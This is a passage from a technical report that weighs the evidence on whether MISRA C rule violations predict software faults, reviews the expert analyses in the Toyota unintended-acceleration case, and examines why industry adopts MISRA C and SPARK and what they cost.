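The 5ESS changes resemble rule fixes more closely than IBM's repairs do, but they included new features and bug fixes. Adding brackets that leave the program's behaviour unchanged is probably safer than any of them. Some rule fixes are riskier. The 2004 edition lets a function return from only one place, and Mackenzie, a programmer who questioned the value of the rules on MISRA's forum, gives the example of a simple test that returns early. To comply, the programmer has to store the result in a new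 variable, put the rest of the function in an `else` branch and return the variable at the end. In a long function, it is easy to make mistakes doing this.

Hatton's figure of 43 is therefore probably much too high. His conclusion could still be right, because the break-even risk of 2.8% is within the range measured for one-line changes.

### Do violations mark the faulty lines?

Hatton compared average rates and did not check which warnings pointed to faults. Boogerd and Moonen checked this in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), using records from the chipmaker NXP. NXP was adopting MISRA C for new projects at the time, so it had no obvious reason to want a poor result.

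The software was a driver, about 91,000 lines of C, for a small card that let a phone receive digital television. Its programmers had not followed a coding standard, so they had not already removed the violations. Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA C 2004 checker on 214 versions and found violations of 72 of the 141 rules. They tracked each violation from version to version to see whether a bug fix changed or deleted its line. Bug fixes involved 17% of all lines in the project's history, so if a rule flagged lines at random, about 17% of those lines would be involved in bug fixes.

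Nine rules did significantly better than that by the researchers' test, and 29 had no hits. The best supported of the nine requires every statement to have an effect. It catches slips such as `c == d;`, which compares two values and discards the result, where the programmer probably meant `c = d;`. Fixes later changed 26% of the 258 lines that broke this rule.

The evidence for some of the others is very weak. Four of the nine rules each had only two violations, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one hit about 31% of the time. These rules pass the test only because it measures how often random picks would do no better than the rule, and ties count as no better.

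Most violations were poor predictors of faults. Boogerd and Moonen sorted the rules into three groups, and in each group at most 7% of violations were involved in a fix, a lower rate than for lines picked at random. Their method misses some useful warnings. If a programmer fixes a fault by adding a forgotten check, no existing line changes, so the method doesn't link any violation to the fault. It also doesn't count faults that nobody had found by the end of the project.

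The researchers also tested whether versions with more violations per line had more known faults per line. While the team was adding features, no rule showed a significant relation. In the later bug-fixing phase, 40 rules showed a positive one. The conclusion of the revised report describes a negative correlation between violations and faults, which contradicts these results. It also gives the nine best rules scores of 24% to 100%, although the highest score in the results is 50%. Both statements may be left over from an earlier version. The line-by-line results are more reliable, because violations can disappear during a bug-fixing phase for reasons unrelated to the faults.

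### Would the same rules work on another project?

*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) repeated the analysis on a larger and more mature component of NXP's television software, with about 40 releases. The checker found violations of 88 rules, ten of which predicted faulty lines. For about half of the 88, no violation fell on a faulty line.

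Boogerd and Moonen write that the two projects share one predictive rule, but their tables show two. One requires a function's declaration to be visible wherever the program calls it. The other advises against mixing `++` or `--` with other operators, as in Hatton's `a[i] = ++i`. Lists of nine and ten rules drawn at random from 88 would share one on average, so two is little more than chance would produce. The two rules together also had only nine hits in the second project. A company therefore can't simply adopt the rules that worked for another team, and Boogerd and Moonen recommend choosing rules for each project and adding more as they prove useful.

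Most of the warnings came from one rule, the 2004 edition's ban on comments that begin with `//`, a style that the 1990 version of C did not have. The text gives the rule's share as 83%, but the table implies about 68% (183,000 of 269,000 violations). Removing such a rule would reduce the number of unhelpful warnings with little loss.

Other noisy rules are more useful, and a project that dropped rules just because they gave many warnings would lose them. Three of the ten predictive rules are also on Hatton's list of the noisiest in the 2004 edition. The rule on implicit conversions between integer types is at the top of that list. In the NXP files that changed during the project, 15% of the violations of this rule were on lines that a fix altered. NXP's software architect had also suspected that violations of the conversion rules indicated real faults, and the team was already correcting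 them.

Boogerd and Moonen could infer little about a release's faults from its total number of violations. This is a reason to distrust any fixed ratio of violations to bugs, such as the one quoted in the litigation over Toyota's throttle software. Among the files that changed, those with no violations of the ten predictive rules still had faults, and Boogerd and Moonen suggest treating such files as if nobody had inspected them.

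### What do MISRA's defenders reply?

MISRA C's defenders, some of whom work for a company that sells a MISRA checker, see the rules differently, as a guide for code review. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* describes a guideline as marking something dangerous, which programmers may do only if they need to, if it is safe, and if a colleague can quickly see that it is both needed and safe.

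Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, sort 175 guidelines into 16 groups by their purpose. These are some of the groups:

| Purpose | Guidelines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse of the language, compiler or library | 41 | Don't read a local variable before setting it |
| Prevent misreading and typing mistakes | 38 | Don't use `sizeof` on an array parameter, which is really a pointer |
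| Restrict features that are hard to use correctly | 28 | Don't allocate memory while the program runs |
| Give the compiler enough information to find mistakes | 14 | Don't let a pointer that permits changes refer to fixed text |
| Make code easier to move to another compiler | 4 | Avoid language extensions |

This is a fair argument against scrapping a rule because it had no hits at NXP. A rule that makes code easier to port or review could be worthwhile even if no bug fix touches a line that breaks it. But the classification doesn't measure those benefits or show that compliance reduces faults.

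The defenders also reject the assumption that programmers must correct every violation. If a change would make the code worse, programmers can leave the code alone and record a deviation. Hatton partly agrees, since he objects to using MISRA C "in an unadulterated form" and calls for careful and selective deviations. Deviations reduce the number of risky changes, but someone still has to consider the warnings. At Hatton's rate, a 100,000-line program would have about 28,000 irrelevant warnings.

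The strongest reply to Hatton is that his calculation holds for old code but not for programmers who follow the rules as they write, because they have nothing to correct. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* quotes advice from the 2012 edition to adopt MISRA C at the start of a project. For existing code with a good record, the edition warns that the risk of introducing a defect may outweigh the benefit of compliance.

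In practice, many programmers write the code first and then edit it until the checker reports no violations. Hatton's calculation applies to those edits, and it would apply equally to the edits a language model makes to get its code through an acceptance gate. His figures don't measure how often a model's edits would introduce faults.

The NXP studies show how well MISRA C violations point to faults in two projects where nobody was trying to follow the rules. They can't settle whether following the rules from the start reduces faults. A direct test would compare similar projects that did and did not do so.

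### How strong is the evidence for today's editions?

When MISRA C was about ten years old, Mackenzie asked on MISRA's forum for studies showing that the guidelines worked. Another user replied that there were many and linked to a bibliography. The person who compiled the bibliography then pointed out that it contained no study of the costs and benefits of coding guidelines. Nobody in the discussion produced one for MISRA C.

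Toolmakers have offered little evidence. Boogerd and Moonen describe a 2006 white paper by Basalaj of Programming Research, which sold the checker used in the study. Basalaj compared warnings with fault records for 18 projects and reported 12 types of warning that were more common in the more faulty projects. The checker had nearly 900 types of warning, so chance alone could have produced 12 such results. The white paper also left out the types that were more common in the less faulty projects.

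No study since 2015 seems to compare violations of MISRA C with recorded faults. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a large study of analysis tools on open-source embedded software, but they looked for security vulnerabilities. Banks (2025) argues in *Avoiding Potential Software Bugs with MISRA C:2025* that programmers should look for bugs early, because a mistake that takes a moment to make can take months to find. Banks chairs the MISRA C working group and works for LDRA, which sells a checker. The argument is reasonable, but it supports early checking of any kind and doesn't show that MISRA's rules are the right ones to check.

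The older results are hard to apply to the current rules. Bagnara and colleagues say that the 2012 edition is clearer than its predecessor and better targeted at real problems, though they give no fault data. The 2012 edition also allows `//` comments in programs written for C99 or later, so the largest source of warnings in NXP's television software would disappear. Hatton's ratio of 1 to 35 could be quite different today.

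There is no good statistical evidence that complying with the 2012 or later editions of MISRA C either reduces or increases faults. The case for compliance is clearest for the rules against undefined behaviour, which is worth avoiding even if it rarely appears in a company's fault records.

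## What did the expert reviews of Toyota's throttle software find?

People who argue that MISRA violations are dangerous lack good statistics, so they often point to one case. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed Toyota's engine software for a fatal crash after hearing that the code broke MISRA C's rules more than 80,000 times. Two teams had examined the source code, one from NASA and one working for people suing Toyota. Both worked under confidentiality terms, so outsiders can't check their findings against the code.

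### From the complaints to the verdict

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) traces the investigations to cars of the 2002 model year. Koopman testified against Toyota as a paid expert, without having seen the source code. Complaints of unintended acceleration became a national issue in August 2009, when a Lexus reached more than 100 mph in San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars to fix the mats and, later, pedals that stuck.

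These cars have an electronic throttle. The accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer, which uses a motor to let more or less air into the engine. A software fault could therefore open the throttle without the driver pressing the pedal. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA didn't find one. When the results came out in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further and said there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

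Michael Barr, an embedded-software consultant, had blogged about NASA's report. Lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him about half a year later (Barr, 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*). In August 2013, Toyota asked a federal court to strike his report, arguing that it was an attempt to introduce a new theory of the defect (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*).

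A jury heard Barr's findings that October in an Oklahoma case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to the driver, Bookout, and the estate of Schwarz, who died. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Koopman knew of no other case about the throttle software that had gone to trial by September 2014, when Toyota was settling hundreds of such cases.

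Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement with the US Justice Department in March 2014 is not evidence of faulty software. Koopman notes that it concerned only what Toyota had told the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. Accounts of the case often list Toyota's other payments, and Bagnara, whose company sells a MISRA checker, includes this settlement in *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (2021).

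### What could each team see?

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes work done from April to August 2010. The team chose the four-cylinder 2005 Camry because it had a consistently high rate of complaints. The team worked in offices controlled by Toyota, on computers Toyota supplied, and couldn't take the code away. Toyota's engineers met the team every day and answered more than 100 formal requests. The program had about 257,000 lines of C, not counting comments and header files, and the comments were in Japanese.

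NASA ran a compiler and three static analysers on the code. It also used a model checker on parts of the throttle control and built simulations, which it compared with real cars. It linked none of the tools' warnings to unintended acceleration.

Barr's team had more time than NASA. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed at the trial, reports that the team had about 18 months of access, in a secure room in Maryland, to code for several models from about 2002 to 2010. Unlike NASA, the team also examined the software in the monitor chip, a second processor that checks the main one.

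Barr also claims that NASA relied on wrong information when it believed that the main processor's memory had error correction, which repairs single bits that flip by accident. Barr and Koopman, both witnesses for the plaintiffs, say the 2005 Camry had no such protection.

### How could the throttle stick open?

Barr's theory starts with the stack, the memory that holds the data of functions that haven't finished running. Each function call adds to the stack. If it outgrows the space reserved for it, it overwrites the memory next to it.

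Toyota had reserved 4,096 bytes for the stack. Its analysis tool calculated that the program would need at most 1,688 bytes, or 41%, but according to the tool's manual, it couldn't account for recursion. NASA found recursion in three places. Toyota said recursion could happen no more than once on any path through the code. NASA traced one of the functions and found two recursive calls, which Toyota's engineers confirmed.

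Barr's team calculated that the stack could be 94% full even without the recursion. The team found that Toyota had left about 350 functions out of its own stack estimate, along with the space the operating system needs to switch between tasks. By Barr's figures, only about 250 bytes remained for recursion.

The memory just past the stack held operating system data, including one bit for each of the program's 24 tasks that recorded whether the task was alive. If a task's bit changed to zero, the operating system would stop running that task. Barr calls this "task death".

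The most important task, which Barr called Task X in court, read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. A separate task drove the throttle motor. If Task X stopped running, the motor task would keep using the last value it had received, and the pedal would have no effect. Task X also contained the fail-safe modes meant to limit engine power, so they would stop too.

A watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it, should catch such a failure. NASA understood that the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog, so the timer would run out if that task stopped. Barr found that a timer interrupt reset it instead, and that the interrupt could continue after most of the tasks had died. According to his summary of vehicle tests and code analysis, the watchdog caught only one of the 24 possible task deaths, and 15 went undetected in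 at least one test. One of those 15 was the death of the idle task, which has the lowest priority, so the watchdog should have caught it if NASA's description was right.

The monitor chip provided one more check. If Task X was dead and the driver pressed or released the brake, the chip would detect a mismatch, cut the throttle after about 200 milliseconds and stall the engine about three seconds later. But if the driver was already braking when Task X died, the chip wouldn't do this until the driver fully released the brake.

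A driver in this position might not be able to stop the car. Pumping the brakes with the throttle open uses up the vacuum that assists them. Koopman cites NHTSA tests in which drivers without that vacuum needed an average of 175 pounds of force on the brake pedal to hold the car against a wide-open throttle, compared with 15 to 44 pounds when the vacuum was intact.

### Which steps did anyone demonstrate?

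| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses recursion | NASA traced it and Toyota confirmed it | Demonstrated |
| The stack can be 94% full before any recursion | Barr's analysis of the code | Calculated |
| The stack overflows, or something else corrupts the operating system's data | Possible causes found in the code, but no recorded case in a car | Inferred |
| The corruption kills Task X | The layout of memory makes it possible | Inferred |
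| The throttle sticks and the watchdog doesn't react | Vehicle tests that begin with the death of the task | Demonstrated |
| This happened in Bookout's car | Skid marks, testimony, no mechanical fault found | Inferred |

In one vehicle test, with a set speed of 68 mph, the throttle stuck after the task died. The car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. This is strong evidence of what follows a task death, but it doesn't show whether or how often task deaths occur on the road.

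Barr lists several faults that could have corrupted memory, including buffer overflows and tasks that interfered with each other's data. NASA had found a small overflow, in which the program wrote 17 bytes to a 16-byte array, but checked it and concluded that the extra byte did no harm.

Radiation can also flip a bit in memory. Koopman estimates 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours for each chip. If the 430,000 Camrys built in a year are each driven for an hour a day, that rate gives about 31 dangerous faults a year. But this figure covers every kind of dangerous fault on the chip. The chance of a flip in the one bit that keeps Task X running must be far smaller, and Koopman's slides don't estimate it.

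Barr acknowledged in court that he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty, explaining that restarting the car clears the evidence. NASA had also noted that the car kept no record when its processor restarted. The lack of any trace is therefore consistent with Barr's theory, but it would also be expected if the software had worked properly.

### The case against the theory

Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. Toyota's software expert testified that no realistic fault could explain the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The plaintiffs replied that 150 feet of skid marks showed she had been braking against an open throttle.

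Some of NASA's results were also favourable to Toyota. Coverity, one of its analysis tools, gave 1.41 warnings per thousand lines of code, or 0.74 if comments and blank lines are counted. NASA regarded a rate near or below one as a sign of a well-managed process. It couldn't analyse the timing of every function, but those it could analyse never needed more than 10% of the time available to them.

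The software engineer David Cummings reviewed the testimony and slides in 2016 and concluded that the evidence didn't support Barr's account of the crash. *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (Cummings, 2017), a later article, describes the accusations against Toyota's engineers as "highly questionable". Cummings hadn't seen the source code either, and several carmakers had hired his company after his initial review.

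The brake check is a serious difficulty for Barr's theory. For the check not to trigger, Bookout's foot must already have been on the brake when Task X died, and she must never have lifted it completely afterwards. Barr argued that many people who pump the brakes don't fully release them. But a driver who is braking has normally taken her foot off the accelerator, so the last throttle value should have been close to idle. For the car to speed up, something must also have changed that value. Barr answered that one corruption event can both kill Task X and change the throttle value, because corrupted memory can damage other data. That is possible, but his slides give no test in which a single fault did both.

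Koopman's lecture predates Cummings's critique but partly answers it. He argues that a system is unsafe if a single fault can make it command a wide-open throttle, whether or not anyone finds the bug. He also points out that a civil case requires only that a cause be more likely than not. The first argument is a sound criticism of the design, and the vehicle tests support it. It doesn't establish what happened in Bookout's car, where the public evidence for a software failure is much weaker.

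### What do the violation counts measure?

The figure of 7,134 violations is the sum of the counts in a table in NASA's report. NASA checked 35 MISRA rules and reported violations of 14, but the correct number is 13 because the table lists rule 19.4 twice. The three largest entries account for 7,037 of the violations, or 99%, and all concern macros, which are names that the compiler replaces with other text, and the `#undef` command, which cancels a macro's definition. NASA used a tool built to check such things, so its count is very little evidence about memory errors.

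Even simple counts depend on the tool. The MISRA check reported seven uses of unions, a feature that lets different variables share the same memory, but elsewhere in the same report NASA counted 156.

Barr's slides give "> 80,000" violations for the full set of rules, without a breakdown. Secondary accounts often say that he used the 2004 edition, but the slides don't specify an edition, and they cite individual rules by both their 1998 and 2004 numbers. The total works out at about 310 violations per thousand lines, or 270 if header files are included. Hatton's figures for ordinary commercial C imply about 290. The tools and rules differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Toyota's code was unusually bad for code that wasn't written to MISRA C.

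The claim of about 11,000 global variables also comes from NASA. It counted 9,273 variables that any part of the program could use, or 11,253 including those visible only within one file. Another NASA count gives 11,528. Fewer of them pose a direct risk of interference between tasks, since the variables NASA lists as used by two or more tasks total 1,479. NASA estimated that checking the 9,273 by hand could take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota said it had done this, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

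Only the plaintiffs' experts report that Toyota's internal standard contained 11 MISRA rules and that the code broke five of them. Toyota had told NASA that its engineers followed about half of MISRA's rules. Both statements could be true, because code can follow a rule that isn't in the company's standard. The trade article *Toyota's killer firmware* wrongly says that Toyota "nailed six" of MISRA's 127 rules. It counts every rule missing from Toyota's standard as one that the code broke, but NASA found no violations of 22 of the 35 rules it checked.

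Some retellings describe the violations as something worse. PVS-Studio's *Toyota*, from a company that sells a code analyser, has the headline "81 514 issues in the code".

### Do 30 violations predict a major bug?

The best-known argument that the rule-violation counts are evidence of danger is that every 30 violations predict one major bug and three minor ones. Koopman attributes the ratio to a 2004 document by Kawana of Toyota, though his version mentions only the major bug. He explains that the data came from infotainment software, which runs things like a car's radio and navigation. Barr showed the jury an extract from Kawana under the title "Violating coding rules causes bugs".

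The ratio gives absurd results for the throttle software. It predicts about 2,700 major bugs from Barr's 80,000 violations but 238 from NASA's 7,134 in the same program, mainly because Barr checked more rules. It predicts 89 major bugs from the 2,659 uses of `#undef` alone, although Toyota could have removed all of those directives without changing what the program does.

A ratio from one kind of software also may not apply to another, as the NXP studies showed for individual rules. An average ratio doesn't show that violations cause bugs either, since a hurried team might produce more of both. Hatton's figures work out to about one real fault per 36 warnings, close to Kawana's ratio, but he used them to argue against correcting every violation.

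### Would compliance have prevented the alleged defects?

Following MISRA C would have prevented some of these problems. Its ban on recursion would have removed the least predictable part of the stack's growth. But Barr's figure of 94% doesn't include recursion, and the errors he found in Toyota's calculation broke no coding rule. MISRA C also requires programs to check the error codes that functions return. Barr says Toyota's code ignored most of the operating system's error codes, which might have revealed a dead task. But a programmer could comply with this rule by checking an error code without responding usefully to the error.

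The more serious criticisms concern the design. Toyota put the throttle calculation and its fail-safes in the same task, had a timer interrupt reset the watchdog, kept no second copy of the throttle command, and used memory without error correction. A program could follow every MISRA C rule and still have all of these weaknesses, and even a SPARK proof would not have covered a stack overflow or a flipped bit.

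Koopman therefore distinguishes MISRA C from MISRA's broader 1994 guidelines, which Toyota did not claim to have followed. Those guidelines cover the development of safety-critical software, and Koopman thinks the throttle would probably have fallen under their second-highest integrity level. He says work at such levels should include removing single points of failure and using watchdogs that detect the death of any task. These measures address the alleged defects much more directly than reducing the number of MISRA C violations would.

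## Who uses these subsets, and why?

There is too little evidence that MISRA C reduces faults to explain its popularity. Companies use it partly because safety standards let them keep using C as long as they restrict it.

### What do the safety standards ask for?

IEC 61508 rates programming languages for each integrity level. exida, a company that certifies safety-critical products, reproduces the ratings for C:

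| Language | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Recommended | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| C with a subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

C++ has the same ratings, and iTeh Standards' *IEC TR 61508-3-3* (2025) describes newer guidance on the risks of object-oriented languages. The additions don't have to include MISRA C, but it is a well-known subset with checkers already on the market.

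These ratings leave teams some freedom. EN 50128, the older rail standard, uses a similar scale, and according to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, a team may omit a highly recommended technique if it explains what it did instead.

ISO 26262, the car standard, requires a language with an unambiguous definition, support for real-time software and support for modular, structured programs. Coding guidelines or the development environment must cover any requirement that the language doesn't meet. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) quotes these requirements from an older edition, and lists topics that the guidelines must cover, including low complexity, language subsets and strong typing. C isn't unambiguously defined because it has undefined behaviour, so a team that uses it needs something like MISRA C, which ISO 26262 cites as a suitable subset.

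SPARK can also meet these requirements. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* argues that Ada already has strong typing and that SPARK is itself a subset. To keep complexity low, NVIDIA's process flags any unproved subprogram with a cyclomatic complexity above 10 (roughly, more than ten independent paths through the code). Proved subprograms are exempt, on the grounds that GNATprove has ruled out run-time errors. That reasoning is only partly convincing, because complicated code is also harder to review for mistakes that cause no run-time error.

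For rail, EN 50128 highly recommends Ada from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Its successor, CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), requires a coding standard with measures against mistakes that the language allows and later verification would miss. The team must identify these mistakes by analysing every feature of the language. For C, MISRA has already done much of this work, although the team must still justify its choice of coding standard. The two rail standards have overlapped, and ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024) gives 30 October 2026 as the date when Slovakia withdraws EN 50128. The committee responsible for EN 50716 plans to add guidance on AI in support tools and programming languages, according to a draft amendment from EVS (2026), Estonia's standards body.

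EN 50128 requires little evidence about the checkers. It puts them in class T2, which covers tools whose faults could corrupt the verification results but not the finished program. The team must justify its choice of tool, have a manual for it and control which version it uses. Only class T3, which includes compilers, also requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. A project could therefore meet the T2 requirements with a MISRA checker that misses violations.

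The aviation standard DO-178C lets developers choose the language. For all but the least critical software, it requires them to define a coding standard that identifies the language or subset they will use. A supplement, DO-333, explains how they can use formal methods, including proof, as evidence in place of some reviews and tests. An aircraft maker can therefore get certification credit for a SPARK proof, but DO-178C doesn't require one.

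### Aviation: from the Ada mandate to C++

The US Department of Defense went much further than any of these standards in 1987, when it required Ada for weapon systems, although projects could apply for waivers. It had sponsored Ada to replace the many languages in its systems, and it dropped the requirement in 1997. The mandate covered Ada as a whole rather than SPARK or the Ravenscar profile specifically, but it supported the compilers and trained programmers that both depend on.

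Lockheed Martin then chose C++ for much of the software in the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. The usual explanation is that Ada programmers and tools were becoming harder to find, which is plausible but rests on the recollections of people involved. The project still restricted its use of C++. Bagnara and colleagues show that the 1998 edition of MISRA C influenced the fighter's C++ rules, which then influenced MISRA's 2008 rules for C++.

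In Britain, the Eurofighter Typhoon programme selected SPARK in the early 1990s for all systems in its highest risk class. At first it used only the subset and flow analysis, because the provers and computers of the time were too weak for more.

The largest well-known SPARK system is iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict aircraft paths and detect conflicts. It replaced paper strips with an electronic display and entered service at the Swanwick control centre in November 2011. SPARK's developers report that it has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK and over 120,000 proof obligations for the absence of run-time errors. Proving that absence does not show that the predicted paths are right. iFACTS is weak evidence of demand from outside companies, because the firm that built it, Altran Praxis, was also developing SPARK at the time.

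### How widespread is MISRA C in cars?

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes a common software architecture for cars, requires basic software modules written in C to conform to MISRA C. Version 4.2 of its general specification referred to the 2004 edition of MISRA C, and version 4.3 moved to the 2012 edition. The specification is good evidence that suppliers face the requirement, though it doesn't show how many meet it.

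The best available survey, a poll of 1,703 firmware designers cited by Bagnara and colleagues, covers embedded software in general. MISRA C was the most widely used coding standard apart from companies' own, and BARR-C came second. More than 40% of respondents followed coding standards based mainly on these two. Bagnara and Hill's company sells a MISRA checker, and their co-author Barr's company publishes BARR-C. Bagnara and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents may not have been a random sample, and the poll is at least six years old. A standard based on MISRA C may also contain only a few of its rules, as Toyota's reportedly did.

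SPARK has some users in the car industry. Just Auto's *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* reports that Zenseact, which develops driver-assistance software, compared several formal methods in 2018 and chose SPARK. Tamatea McGlinn of Zenseact says the company had expected to meet the ASIL C and D requirements in C++ but found the language too complex for this to be practical. The article ends by promoting AdaCore's products, and it doesn't say how much code Zenseact has written in SPARK.

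### What do railway companies use?

For rail, the standards' recommendations are better documented than companies' practice. AdaCore promotes GNATcheck for enforcing coding rules and SPARK for proof, but its guide to EN 50128 names no railway that uses them. *EN 50716 Railway Applications*, from Verifysoft, also a tool vendor, notes that the new standard highly recommends coding standards even for software with no safety function.

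Some railway projects have used formal proof without using SPARK. The developers of the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, wrote its safety software using the B method. Engineers start with a mathematical specification, add detail in stages and prove that each stage agrees with the one before. A tool then translated the result into Ada.

### Why did NVIDIA choose SPARK?

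NVIDIA is the best-documented recent adopter of SPARK, although AdaCore published most of the documents. In February 2019, AdaCore announced that NVIDIA would rewrite selected security-critical firmware, the software built into a device, from C into Ada and SPARK. NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* confirms that the plan covered "certain firmware elements" and says the aim was to reduce human error. The fullest account is AdaCore's 2022 case study, *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*. It quotes NVIDIA's engineers at length, but AdaCore had an incentive to choose favourable quotations.

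Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's vice president of software security, wanted to know when a team had finished checking its code. Testing couldn't establish this, because a program that passes every test may still have a vulnerability. His team suggested that NVIDIA stop using C, an idea he called "fairly heretical". With SPARK, NVIDIA could prove properties of its code, and because SPARK can be linked with C, it could convert only the code that was worth the effort. Ada also had mature tools, some of them open source, so NVIDIA could continue without the vendor, AdaCore, if necessary.

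In the last quarter of 2018, a small team at NVIDIA tried SPARK on two C programs. One was a root of trust, the code that several other security processors rely on. The other ran under a real-time operating system and resized protected regions. The team converted nearly all of both programs in three months, but AdaCore doesn't say how large the programs were. NVIDIA's safety assessor accepted the mixture of SPARK and C, and preferred SPARK to C or C++ for safety-critical work if the developers had enough training.

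NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than 50 by the second quarter of 2022. The company first used AdaCore's courses and later set up its own. It had over 25,000 employees at the time, so about one in 500 had this training.

Some staff had doubts. Managers asked how they would find enough engineers and whether projects would run late. James Xu, who managed security for graphics software, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He later called the actual delay "a minor annoyance", at least when teams used SPARK for small, well-isolated pieces of code. Cameron Buschardt, an operating system engineer, described his first attempts to prove difficult algorithms as "disastrous", but became an enthusiast after the learning period.

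By 2022, NVIDIA was using SPARK in code that starts its processors, code that checks firmware before it runs, and parts of an operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. Xu's group at NVIDIA mainly wanted to prove that its code had no run-time errors. Buschardt, also at NVIDIA, needed to prove as well that critical code matched his model of what it should do.

A later talk at the DEF CON security conference describes a similarly selective approach. In *Proving Safety at Scale*, Bristol quotes NVIDIA's Marko Mitic as saying that engineers can call C or assembly code from SPARK, but must test what they can't prove. Bristol, who works in marketing at AdaCore, also reports that NVIDIA had shipped more than a billion control processors by 2024. We can't tell from that figure how many of them run SPARK code.

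Some of the claims in the case study are too broad. Xu says he can tell auditors not to bother looking for misused pointers or overflows, because "Those things can't exist." This is true only of fully proved code, and only if the proof's assumptions hold.

NVIDIA's published SPARK process, first developed with AdaCore, covers car software up to ASIL D. It applies only to software units written entirely in Ada and excludes concurrency and the conversion of existing C code. The certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the first version, but NVIDIA doesn't promise that TÜV SÜD will accept work that follows the process, or claim that the process describes its current internal practice. AdaCore's *High Assurance Software Solutions for the Automotive Industry* says only that Ada and SPARK "complement" the development of some of the most critical parts of NVIDIA's driving software.

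### Why did MISRA C spread further than SPARK?

A company has to change less to adopt MISRA C than to adopt SPARK. With MISRA C, it can keep its compilers, programmers and most of its existing code, and add a checker. To adopt SPARK, it has to train people in another language and in proof. The doubts at NVIDIA and the usual account of the Joint Strike Fighter support this explanation, but they come from two organisations and don't measure how much staffing matters in general.

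A team can also adopt MISRA C gradually. The exida article describes a car project that began with thousands of warnings, half of them from seven rules that were easy to satisfy. The developers removed many of these over a weekend with scripts, then worked on the rest for about three years. The rules on type conversion were harder to satisfy. Programmers tried combinations of conversions until the tool stopped reporting warnings, and some of the resulting code calculated wrong answers, which is the danger Hatton warned about.

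SPARK was much harder to adopt gradually before its 2014 redesign. NVIDIA's piecemeal conversion shows that gradual adoption is now easier. Without user counts from before and after the redesign, it's impossible to say how much it affected adoption.

The best-documented explanation for MISRA C's use is that customers and standards call for it. AUTOSAR names it, and MISRA says that many software projects require its guidelines, though it gives no number. A supplier that sells to several carmakers has a reason to use the same rules everywhere. Newer languages start at a disadvantage. *MISRust* (2026), for example, notes that Rust still lacks the coding guidelines that ISO 26262 requires. But a customer's demand may not create a lasting preference, since Lockheed Martin chose C++ once Ada was no longer compulsory.

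The market for tools probably also contributes to MISRA C's popularity. At least ten companies sell MISRA checkers, and each has a reason to advertise the rules. SPARK depends mainly on AdaCore, so a buyer has to worry about relying on one supplier, as NVIDIA did. The large market for MISRA tools may also be a result of MISRA C's popularity, because companies make tools for rules that many customers already use.

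Legal exposure is the explanation with the least evidence. The Toyota trial can't explain how MISRA C first became popular, because MISRA C had reached its third edition before the verdict in October 2013. After the trial, though, a manufacturer might well fear having to explain thousands of rule violations to a jury.

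## What do the subsets cost, and how reliable are the published figures?

A company that adopts a subset pays most of the cost early and saves money later, mainly through less testing and rework. It trains staff and buys tools before anyone writes code. SPARK users then write contracts and complete proofs, while MISRA C users work through warnings and document exceptions. Either group may also have to restructure old code.

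Published accounts rarely separate these items. Most figures for SPARK come from Praxis, the company that developed and sold it, and concern projects from the 1990s and early 2000s.

### Where did the effort go on SHOLIS?

The most detailed breakdown of effort is for SHOLIS, the system for ship-based helicopters. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) puts the total at 19 person-years. King was at the University of York, and his three co-authors worked for Praxis, which wrote the software. The team specified the system in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved properties of that specification. It then wrote the program in SPARK, proved it free of run-time errors, and proved that the safety-critical parts met the specification.

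The program had 27,000 lines of Ada and 74,000 lines of annotations. About 44,000 of the annotation lines recorded which inputs could affect which outputs, something GNATprove can now work out from the code. Another 20,000 were for proof, including one postcondition of 315 lines.

King and colleagues don't report lines per day. At 220 working days a year, 19 person-years is 4,180 days, or about 6 lines of Ada a day. If annotations, comments and blank lines count too, the program has 133,000 lines and the rate is 32 a day. A productivity figure therefore means little without a definition of what counts as a line.

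*The Value of Verification*, an earlier paper on the same project, shows how much effort each kind of checking took and how many of the faults it found. The last column is faults found divided by effort.

| Activity | Share of effort | Share of faults found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 2.5% | 16% | 6.4 |
| Unit tests | 25% | 16% | 0.6 |
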